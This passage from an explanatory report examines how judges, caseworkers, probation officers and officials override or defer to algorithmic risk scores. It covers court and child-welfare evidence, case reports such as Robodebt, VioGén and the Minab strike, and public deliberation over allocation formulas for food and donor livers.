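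Lenient decisions, meaning those without cash bail, rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, for whom there was no new recommendation. Part of this rise may have come from the score, because the policy also required judges to consider it and some had been ignoring it. To estimate how often judges had already been using the score, Albright compared how decisions changed at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice does not, before and after the policy. The comparison implied that judges had been using the label in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, she estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. If judges had previously set no cash bail for 50 out of 100 such defendants, they would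 now set none for 65 to 70.

She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Judges could see without a score that these defendants were low-risk, but the share of lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright attributes this to blame. If a judge releases someone without cash bail and he commits a crime, people will hold her responsible, but if the state recommended the release, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. This is the personal penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, and here it favours leniency. The court records are consistent with this account but don't prove it, since a judge might also follow the recommendation because she takes it as the state's considered policy on who should have to pay for release.

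In either case, the advice changed decisions without improving anyone's estimate of risk. Judges probably made some of the earlier cash bail orders to protect themselves, or because they had never been told clearly what the state wanted, rather than because they mispredicted risk or had private information. Albright's estimates concern the bail decision, so they do not show whether the additional lenient decisions turned out well.

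Advice can influence judges even when it is wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentences in Maryland where officials had miscalculated the recommended term. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges were more lenient when the miscalculated recommendation for a violent offence was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high.

### Leniency towards the young in Virginia

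The overrides by judges in Virginia look more like a disagreement about values. In the early 2000s the state began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies and to recommend that those with low scores avoid jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges spared only 44% of the people with this recommendation, and 16% of those without it. The score had some influence, since defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it. But the overall incarceration rate for these crimes did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

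To find out why judges overrode the official score, Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk model from a wider set of court records. If judges had a better idea of the risk, their overrides might have matched the new model's predictions, but they did not. Judges were more lenient with young defendants, and those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid incarceration than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Women and unemployed people also received more leniency.

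Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises a risk score. Courts have also long treated it as a reason for mercy, since young people are more impulsive and easier to lead astray. Stevenson, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, warns that a judge who relies on a score may never weigh one consideration against the other, because how much the score depends on age is not fully transparent. Judges in Virginia seem to have weighed them anyway. After the state introduced its risk assessment tool, the chance of incarceration for people under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

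This does not rule out the possibility that judges underestimated how often young people reoffend. The researchers infer otherwise from the long tradition of leniency, not from the data. The test of whether judges had better information is also limited, because the alternative model used only recorded facts. It could not have detected that a judge had picked out the young defendants with the most supportive families. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) are rightly cautious in the published version, calling the overrides "suggestive of alternative objectives".

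They suspect that the same reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions, where the law may not allow for it. If so, studies that treat every bail decision as a prediction have exaggerated judges' errors. Angelova and colleagues analysed defendants of different ages separately and found similar results in each group, so mercy towards the young probably does not explain why most judges in their city did worse than the tool.

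If Virginia's judges are right about young offenders, the state could build their view into the recommendation and apply it to everyone. Leaving it to overrides makes a teenager's sentence depend on which judge he gets. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, one judge likened using the score to consulting psychics, and only about half of the state's judges said they always or almost always considered it.

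Judges also used their discretion in less defensible ways. Among defendants in the highest risk category, they were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare a black defendant than a white one with a similar score and guideline sentence. Riley (2024) cites other evidence that judges' overrides more often favour white defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier paper in which Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was black.

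In *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, Stevenson and Doleac explain that Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only make sentencing recommendations harsher, by raising the top of the suggested range by as much as 300%. Sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, but sentences for rape fell, which nobody had intended. One possible reason is that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. Several judges had told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. This explanation is close to Albright's account of Kentucky, though for Virginia it is still a guess.

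### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from the Allegheny hotline, where a technical fault put wrong scores on some screens. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores for 10,946 referrals that staff could choose whether to investigate.

When the screen showed a score that was too low, the odds that staff would investigate were about 1.7 times those for referrals with the same true score shown correctly, even though a low score should have reassured them. The likely reason is that the fault was not random and tended to affect families who were in more trouble than even the corrected score indicated. Once staff had opened an investigation, the odds that the county would offer services or reopen an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high for these families, which suggests that staff were right to investigate.

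These overrides therefore seem to reflect better information. Staff had heard the call, and they could read the county's records directly, including the entries that the tool had wrongly counted as zero. Because they did not rely on the score alone, they could override it correctly without knowing that it contained an error. This evidence is limited because the county itself decides who gets services, so its decision is not an independent check on whether a child was in danger.

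The evidence on the opposite mistake was less reassuring. In 41 referrals the screen wrongly displayed the "mandatory screen-in" flag. Staff investigated a larger share of these than of similar referrals without the flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. De-Arteaga and colleagues see this as a possible sign of automation bias, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

Many of the staff had learned to read case records before the tool existed. A newcomer who has always worked with a score might not catch the same faults, but the researchers could not test this.

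They also compared different groups' investigation rates with the rates that would have resulted from investigating the same number of referrals, chosen solely by the tool's highest scores.

| Share of referrals investigated | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
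| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 percentage points with staff making the decisions and 15 for the tool alone. The gap between poorer and other neighbourhoods was 1 point with staff and 11 for the tool alone.

At any given score, staff were more likely to investigate a referral that involved a black child, both before and after the county introduced the tool. Their racial gap was still smaller than the tool's because referrals with black children had higher scores on average and staff followed the scores only loosely.

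Whether the smaller gap is fairer or safer depends on why black children scored higher. If they were in greater danger, narrowing the gap could leave more of them at risk. If their scores were higher because neighbours and officials report black families more readily, staff were right to discount them. Investigation rates cannot show which explanation is correct. The comparison also used the first version of the tool, which still predicted repeat reports, so the current model might produce a smaller gap on its own.

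### Explaining a score away

Databases usually record decisions without the reasoning behind them, but the transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues obtained from the Douglas County trial show how teams reasoned. Teams in the trial saw the score only after reaching an initial view. The transcripts cover 41 meetings, in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment for about 12 minutes each.

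Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but made little use of those in between. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". If a score matched what the team had already decided, they took it as confirmation, and the researchers found no instance of anyone questioning such a score. When a score differed from their decision, they looked for faults in the tool.

Some of the faults caseworkers found in the tool were real gaps in its information. The data might not show that a family was already working with a social worker, and did not include a caller's description of a fresh injury. The score might also count old allegations against a parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. But caseworkers also misunderstood the tool. They often assumed that the score reflected parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use, and one team explained a low score by saying that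 the family's history contained only a single drink-driving charge.

At other times the disagreement was about what deserves an investigation. Caseworkers did not think a parent's regular drinking justified one unless it put the child in immediate danger, such as when the parent drove drunk. The score predicted removal from home, not whether someone should visit that week, so a team could accept a high score as accurate and still reasonably close the case.

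Only two decisions changed because of a score, both towards more scrutiny. In one, a score of 16 led a team to re-examine cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 prompted caseworkers to alert colleagues who already had an open case on the child. The transcripts do not record what happened to the children, so nobody can tell how many of the other disagreements the teams got right. But people who look for faults only in the scores they dislike will defend their judgement just as firmly when it is mistaken as when it rests on good information.

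### Probation officers who raise the risk level

Selective labels are much less of a problem in probation, because the people officers assess live in the community and can be rearrested whatever risk level they receive. Researchers can therefore compare the tool's rating with the officer's for the same person. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) did so in *Risk Assessment Overrides* for 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. A 15-item tool placed each person in one of four risk levels, from low to high. Officers overrode 10.6% of the ratings, nearly always upwards.

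About half of these overrides followed policies for particular groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. Officers made the rest at their own discretion. The table shows how well the levels distinguished overridden people who were rearrested within two years from those who were not.

| Reason for the override | People | AUC of the original level | AUC of the new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
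| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the earlier studies that Cohen and colleagues review also found that overrides made ratings less accurate. In one group of Canadian adults, officers overrode 35% of ratings for people convicted of sex offences and 15% for everyone else, and the new ratings predicted reoffending less well. Among young Canadians, the rates were 74% for those with sexual offences and 42% for the others, every override was upwards, and accuracy again fell. Overrides were rarer in another Canadian study, at 6.5%, and more often downwards than upwards, but they still reduced the AUC. In Ohio's youth justice system, officers overrode 7% of ratings, and the small loss of accuracy could have been due to chance.

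The sex-offence overrides are the hardest to call mistakes. Officials doubted that a general tool could predict sexual offending, and they wanted to protect the public from an especially serious crime. The seriousness of the crime can justify a lower threshold for close supervision, and an AUC for rearrest of any kind doesn't reflect it. The belief that officers could judge the risk better than the tool is harder to defend, because in the study of young Canadians their overrides also made predictions of sexual reoffending less accurate.

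A good reason to supervise someone more closely does not justify changing their risk level. The federal policy moved 93% of the people it covered to the top level, which grouped people with a 6.5% rearrest rate with people whose rate was 25%. An officer who looked only at the new level could no longer tell them apart. An agency could avoid this by recording a person's risk of reoffending separately from how closely it wants to supervise them.

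The discretionary overrides look more like errors. Officers most often cited drug or alcohol problems, which made up a quarter of the recorded reasons. The tool already covers substance abuse, so the officers may have counted the same fact twice, as Green and Chen's participants did with criminal records.

Another possible explanation is that closer supervision prevented some crimes. If an officer moves people whose true risk is 30% to a higher risk level and supervision halves that risk, the records will show a 15% rearrest rate and her decision will look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate is 15% under both the original and the new levels. But both sets of levels cover the same people, so the two rates had to match. The data cannot show how much of the lost accuracy is due to effective supervision.

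Federal policy already included the safeguards that people usually propose for overrides. Officers had to justify each discretionary override in full and get a supervisor to approve it. Even so, the risk levels after an override ranked people less accurately than the original levels.

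## Case reports of scoring systems that failed

Override records cover thousands of decisions but contain little detail about each one. When a system does serious harm, judges, auditors and journalists look much more closely at what staff saw, how long they had to decide and who ignored the warnings. Six cases from welfare, policing, health insurance and war have been examined this way, though some are far better documented than others.

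| System | What the machine produced | What a person had to judge | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | A debt based on average income | Usually nothing before the demand went out | Complaints, tribunal rulings and a royal commission |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | A risk score for each application | Whether a high-scoring application was improper | Parents, journalists and the privacy regulator |
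| VioGén, Spain | A level of risk of further domestic violence | Whether the level should be higher | Killings of women with low scores, and an outside audit |
| nH Predict, United States | A forecast of how much care a patient would need | Whether to keep paying for care | Lawsuits, still undecided |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | A label: worth investigating or not | Whether the application was in order | The city's own pilot |
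| Maven, used in Iran | Reportedly, a recommended target | Whether to attack it | The destruction of a school |

### A debt that nobody checked

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme investigated a programme for recovering benefits that the government believed it had overpaid since 2010–11. The programme relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly across the year, but entitlement depended on what the person earned each fortnight.

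Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefit for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the rules withdraw 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned, she appears to owe A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$6,500 in total, although she was entitled to every payment. An expert who wrote a report for the commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

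Until Robodebt, staff checked discrepancies between a person's tax record and reported earnings before raising a debt, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under the scheme, the recipient had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. The government treated a discrepancy as proof of a debt, when it might sensibly have used it to choose whom to check.

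Tribunal members reviewed individual Robodebt cases on appeal and repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling corrected one person's debt, but nobody with power over the whole scheme acted on the pattern. The public was criticising Robodebt heavily by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA, yet the government kept it going until November 2019. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

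In early 2015, before the scheme began, the social services department also warned that the plan might need a change in the law, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose the use of income averaging, and the commission found the proposal misleading.

These facts are very well established. The commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A caseworker who could see fortnightly earnings would probably have stopped many of the false debts. But reviewing each case could not have given the scheme a legal basis, and the people overseeing it had been told it lacked one.

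### A score without reasons

In the Netherlands, the tax authority's benefits office used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit, which about 583,000 households received. Staff then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they were not told why a score was high. Such a reviewer can search the file for anything odd, but can't tell whether a doubtful invoice or the applicant's nationality raised the score.

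The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the benefits office had processed nationality data and later fined the tax service €2.7 million. It ruled that inspectors were wrong to record second nationalities and to consider them when choosing which families to check for fraud, as Dutch News reported in *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

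Parents could not correct the errors either. The office asked them for more evidence of their entitlement but refused to tell them what was missing or which facts it thought were false. Journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not find out how the model worked. Tens of thousands of parents and carers faced false accusations of fraud before the scandal became public in 2018. The office stopped using the model in July 2020, but in November 2021 the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) was still answering questions about it in parliament and responding to a complaint that the ministry kept failing to volunteer information.

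The false accusations and the unlawful use of nationality data are well established, but it is less clear how much of the harm the model caused. Investigators also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childcare agency. The office often demanded all of a family's benefit back over a small mistake, which made each false positive ruinous. A better model or better-informed reviewers would have reduced the number of families affected, but the penalty would have been just as unreasonable.

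### Spanish police and the 95% figure

When a woman in Spain reports domestic violence, a police officer asks her questions and enters the answers into VioGén, which returns a risk level from none to extreme. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that the level determines how the police protect her. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest, they give her an alarm button.

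In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband was out of custody the next day, and seven weeks later he killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a syndicated New York Times article, also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall.

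Officers could raise a score if they thought the danger was greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, concludes in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that the decision is being left to an algorithm. The figure is suspicious but does not prove this, because the officer fills in the questionnaire and some of her judgement is therefore already in the score, as it was for the Catalan prison staff who adjusted their ratings. To tell whether officers were accepting scores without considering them, a researcher would need to know how long they spent on each case, or whether they raised the score more often for women who were later attacked.

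Deaths among women with low scores are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the police assess 100,000 women. They rate 90,000 as low-risk, and 1 in 5,000 of these women is later killed, or 18 in total. They rate the other 10,000 as high-risk, and 1 in 1,000 is killed, or 10 in total. Most of the women killed have low scores, but a woman with a high score is five times as likely to be killed. Journalists could accurately report 18 terrible deaths among women rated low-risk, even though the tool sorts women usefully by risk.

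The Spanish authorities made it hard for outsiders to settle the matter. The psychologist in charge of VioGén declined to disclose its exact formula. From 2018 Eticas offered the interior ministry a free, confidential audit. The ministry never accepted, so Eticas tried to reconstruct the system from outside. Of the women its researchers interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their own score. Interviews like these can reveal faults but are a poor guide to how common they are. Still, the low share of women who knew their score points to a missed chance to catch errors, because a woman who doesn't know that the police consider her safe can't correct them if they are wrong.

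In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of its domestic violence system after questions about the system's effectiveness (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

### What an insurer's clinicians decided

Nobody outside the companies being sued in America over nH Predict yet knows how much judgement their reviewers exercised. The tool forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public health insurance for older Americans. The families of two dead patients sued in 2023. According to an *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, they claim that the companies used the program to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements.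 Humana, another insurer, faces a similar suit.

The plaintiffs say the tool overrode the judgement of patients' doctors. In their original complaint, they also alleged that managers disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from its forecasts. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to what help a patient may need.

Chipman and Graham, two lawyers, explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026) that the plan documents promised that clinicians would make these decisions. The court may therefore have to consider what that promise requires. A clinician might formally satisfy it by signing every denial, while the forecast in effect determines when payment stops.

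The best-known statistic in the case is the complaint's allegation that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. The complaint also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with the strongest claims may be more likely to appeal, which would make the error rate among the other 9,980 denials lower than 90%. But many people with a strong claim are too ill to appeal, so the rate could be just as high. This is the selective labels problem again, except that patients rather than judges determine which outcomes become known.

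In February 2025 a judge let only part of the suit proceed. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those documents may show what the clinicians saw and how their managers treated disagreement. In August the two sides were still disputing a late change to the company's defence, as the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows. The court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true.

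### A careful model that failed its pilot

Amsterdam set out to avoid another benefits scandal. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city's model, Smart Check, used 15 data points to label applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the result. A council of citizens commented on the model's design and use (Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, *Slimme Check*, 2024). When tests showed bias, the city revised the model and tried the new version on live applications from April to July 2023.

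According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summaries of the journalists' investigation, the pilot still showed some bias, including against women, and the city abandoned the system. Officials had also found that it was not effective enough.

A model can pass a test on old records and fail on new applicants for several reasons. The old records cover people whom staff had chosen to investigate, who may differ from applicants in general. Reducing the weight on facts associated with one group increases the influence of other facts, which may be associated with another group. An employee at the end of the process could clear a woman whom the model had wrongly flagged, but only after someone had examined her affairs. The employee could do nothing about the unflagged applicants who escaped this scrutiny, because she never received their files.

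Amsterdam found the failure because it had decided in advance to look for one, and it later gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how each had treated applicants. Lighthouse Reports, one of the newsrooms that analysed them, had earlier learned that Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's model may have been no worse than theirs. Abandoning it did not show that staff choose more fairly by themselves, and finding out would require measuring their choices in the same way.

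### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and other counts are slightly higher. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets.

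EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that gives one account, in which Maven contributed to the strike. Bloomberg's sources, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. In this account, the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

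The other account puts the fault with people and old data. The retired general David Petraeus, giving his own assessment rather than an inquiry's findings, said he believed that AI had helped with targeting but that a person made the final decision. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that the military's investigation found that officers had made a targeting mistake while attacking a naval base that had once included the school building. Human Rights Watch rejects the idea that this was a blameless error.

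These accounts agree that the records were out of date. Petraeus and Bloomberg's sources could both be right, since a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on a recommendation. The unresolved questions are how much Maven's recommendation influenced the officers and whether they would have noticed the school if they had worked more slowly. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026.

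If the record was wrong, an officer who checked Maven's output against it would have found a match. To catch the error, he would have needed a recent photograph or a colleague whose job was to look for civilians. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). That could help only if the new checks use fresh evidence instead of repeating the comparison with old files.

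### Why reviewers let errors through

Organisations usually buy these systems to handle more cases with the same staff. Careful review uses up the time saved, so managers have a reason to keep it short. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, says reviewers had very little time for each target in Iran. But the shortage of time was partly a staffing decision. Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending an extra 20 minutes on each would have taken about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people. A serious check might need several specialists per target, but an army that can strike 1,000 targets in a day could presumably find them.

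Reviewers can do less with the time they have when they do not know the reasons for a score. The Dutch reviewers did not know why the model had flagged a case, so they could not test the reason. Explanations might not have been enough, since they did little to improve accuracy in laboratory experiments. Staff at the Allegheny hotline caught faulty scores without any explanation, so reviewers seem to need evidence that the model has not already processed, and the authority to act on it.

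Some organisations also give staff reasons not to disagree with the software. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, a clinician who departed from the forecast risked her job. In Spain the pressure may have been subtler. An officer who keeps a low score can point to the software if the woman is later attacked, while one who raises scores uses up protection that other women need. Training can warn people about automation bias, but it will not help when a reviewer sees the error but decides that pointing it out is not worth the trouble.

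Without feedback, an organisation cannot tell that any of this is happening. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. Somebody must also have a duty to act on the feedback, because the Australian government carried on despite feedback from its tribunals. Except in the Amsterdam pilot, it was mostly outsiders who exposed these failures, and many of them were the people who had been harmed.

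These causes reinforce each other. A reviewer who has two minutes for each case and can't see the reasons for the score will rarely find an error, so she rarely overrides the score. Her manager sees that she almost always agrees with the system, concludes that the system is accurate, and gives her more cases.

### Failures that leave no record

Case reports show how a failure can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often failures occur, because people investigate these systems when something has gone wrong. This selection can also mislead anyone looking for causes. In the Colorado trial where a score seems to have reduced children's injuries, the teams also worked quickly and saw little more than a number. Haste and unexplained scores are plausible causes of failure, but they don't always lead to it.

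Comparing machines with people by their scandals is also biased against machines, because their errors are easier to discover. A computer makes the same mistake in every case that fits its rule and leaves a log, so a single inquiry can uncover hundreds of thousands of false debts. If 500 caseworkers each misjudge a few families in different ways, no one may ever connect the errors. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, has an entry on the killings of women whom VioGén rated as low-risk, which reproduces Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System* (2022). The database would not include a woman killed after an officer sent her home on instinct, before the police had any software.

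Unaided human error usually gets as much attention as a failed scoring system only when it kills many people at once. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew had no AI, and investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel.

Studies of many decisions are a better basis for comparison than a single vivid case. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the technology reduced it. The fighting may have changed in other ways over the same period, so the software may not have caused the increase. But the study provides evidence about a whole campaign, which the strike on Minab cannot.

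## Surveys and public deliberation about which values a score should carry

Even if Amsterdam had checked every Smart Check result perfectly, it would not have known how many honest applicants it was fair to investigate in order to catch one fraud. That is a value judgement, and people who would gladly leave the calculation to a machine usually want to make such judgements themselves. No later event can prove a value judgement wrong, so researchers can't score it as they would a forecast. But they can test whether people give the same answer twice, measure how far people disagree, and observe what happens when a group tries to turn its values into a formula.

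### Deliberating before the analysis

In 1996, thirteen years after the Red Book, the National Academies' research council published a second report on risk, *Understanding Risk*. Its opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, distinguishes analysis, in which experts answer factual questions by methods that others can repeat, from deliberation, in which people discuss, reflect and try to persuade one another. In the Red Book's scheme, assessors finished their work and then summarised it for managers. The 1996 committee wanted deliberation to begin earlier, so that the people affected could help decide what the experts studied, and to resume whenever new results arrived.

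One of its examples is a hazardous-waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio. Analysts studied the risks before, during and after construction, and a series of test burns only increased the controversy. Some opponents feared that a new incinerator would encourage industry to produce more hazardous waste. Another worry was that by the time of the test burns, investors would have put so much money into the plant that the government could not refuse it. Better emissions measurements could not resolve either concern.

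A Florida power company did better in choosing a site for a new plant in 1989. Its staff and an outside environmental advisory group agreed on criteria for ruling sites out and on how much each should count. Consultants applied these weights, and the group refined them after seeing the results. By the fifth round, six sites were left to rank.

The committee insisted that a regulator cannot use analysis to determine whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is worse than a 15% risk for each of two people.

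The evidence that deliberation improves decisions was limited. The National Academies committee admitted that many of its examples had never been carefully evaluated and that nobody had clearly defined success. It also accepted concerns about cost and practicality as legitimate, and recommended standard procedures for routine decisions. A child-protection hotline makes thousands of routine decisions under one contentious policy, so a county following this advice would deliberate about the outcome and the threshold rather than each referral.

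### Voting on who gets the food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, tried to use voting to turn its supporters' values into a formula for choosing who receives donated food. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. Dispatchers had chosen the recipients, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations design a new way to choose recipients.

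Each of the 23 participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The questions gave facts such as the driving time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last delivery, and a computer inferred how much weight the participant gave to each. Most participants also wrote their own points system. Of the 15 who finished the study, ten chose the computer's version over their own as the one that represented them better.

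When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the Borda count, a voting method, combines the rankings. With m organisations, the one in position k on a ranking gets m − k points, and the organisation with the highest total ranks first. On average, participants gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice.

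The researchers ran the formula on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index in the table is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The simulation included only some of the constraints dispatchers faced, so the real gains might be smaller. Still, the old pattern seems to have come from habit rather than values anyone would have defended.

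The groups in *WeBuildAI* agreed on principles more than on weights. All favoured short drives and needier recipients, but staff put much more weight on driving time and on the date of the last donation. One volunteer, who cared most about poverty and access to food, trusted the charity less after seeing its staff's weights. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about driving time, and learned that several did not.

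The voting rule also affects the result. Suppose 55 of 100 votes rank three organisations A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for each first place and one for each second, A gets 110 points and B gets 145, so B wins although a majority prefers A. If C closes for the day, A beats B by 55 to 45 and gets the food instead, even though every vote ranks C below B.

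A group can build a formula that its members recognise as their own and still leave out the people it affects most. Here, the people who eat the food had no vote. The researchers explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white.

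Rachel Freedman and colleagues took a more cautious approach to allocating kidneys in 2020. They asked members of the public to choose between pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health, and turned the answers into weights. Their algorithm used the weights only to break ties between plans that would give the same number of people a transplant. In simulations, the exact weights hardly mattered once the order of the patient types was fixed, but some types did clearly worse than they would have without a ranking.

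### A liver for whoever gains most in five years

The United Kingdom has used a formula of this kind on real patients since 2018, where it does far more than break ties. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre gave priority to the patients it judged most in need. The new system aims for more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

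For most patients, a computer now calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 28 facts about the donor and the recipient:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

Both figures cover only the next five years. The liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score in the country, and the British Liver Trust says that the patient's doctors then decide whether it is suitable. If they decline, the offer passes to the next patient. They can't redirect the liver to another patient on their ward, even if they think that patient's score is too low.

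The five-year limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and forty with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and twelve with. The younger patient would gain 37 years and the older one 11. If only the first five years count, the gains are two and four years, so the older patient gets the liver. Real scores show the same pattern. The table gives median predictions for patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, where the two age groups were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease.

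| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days of survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days of survival with one, out of five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost everyone is expected to do well for five years after a transplant, so the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, attribute the five-year limit to convenience, because the developers had only five years of follow-up data readily available. A patient group had warned in 2015 that the limit would undervalue young lives. According to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than those over 60, and the gap later grew to 156 days.

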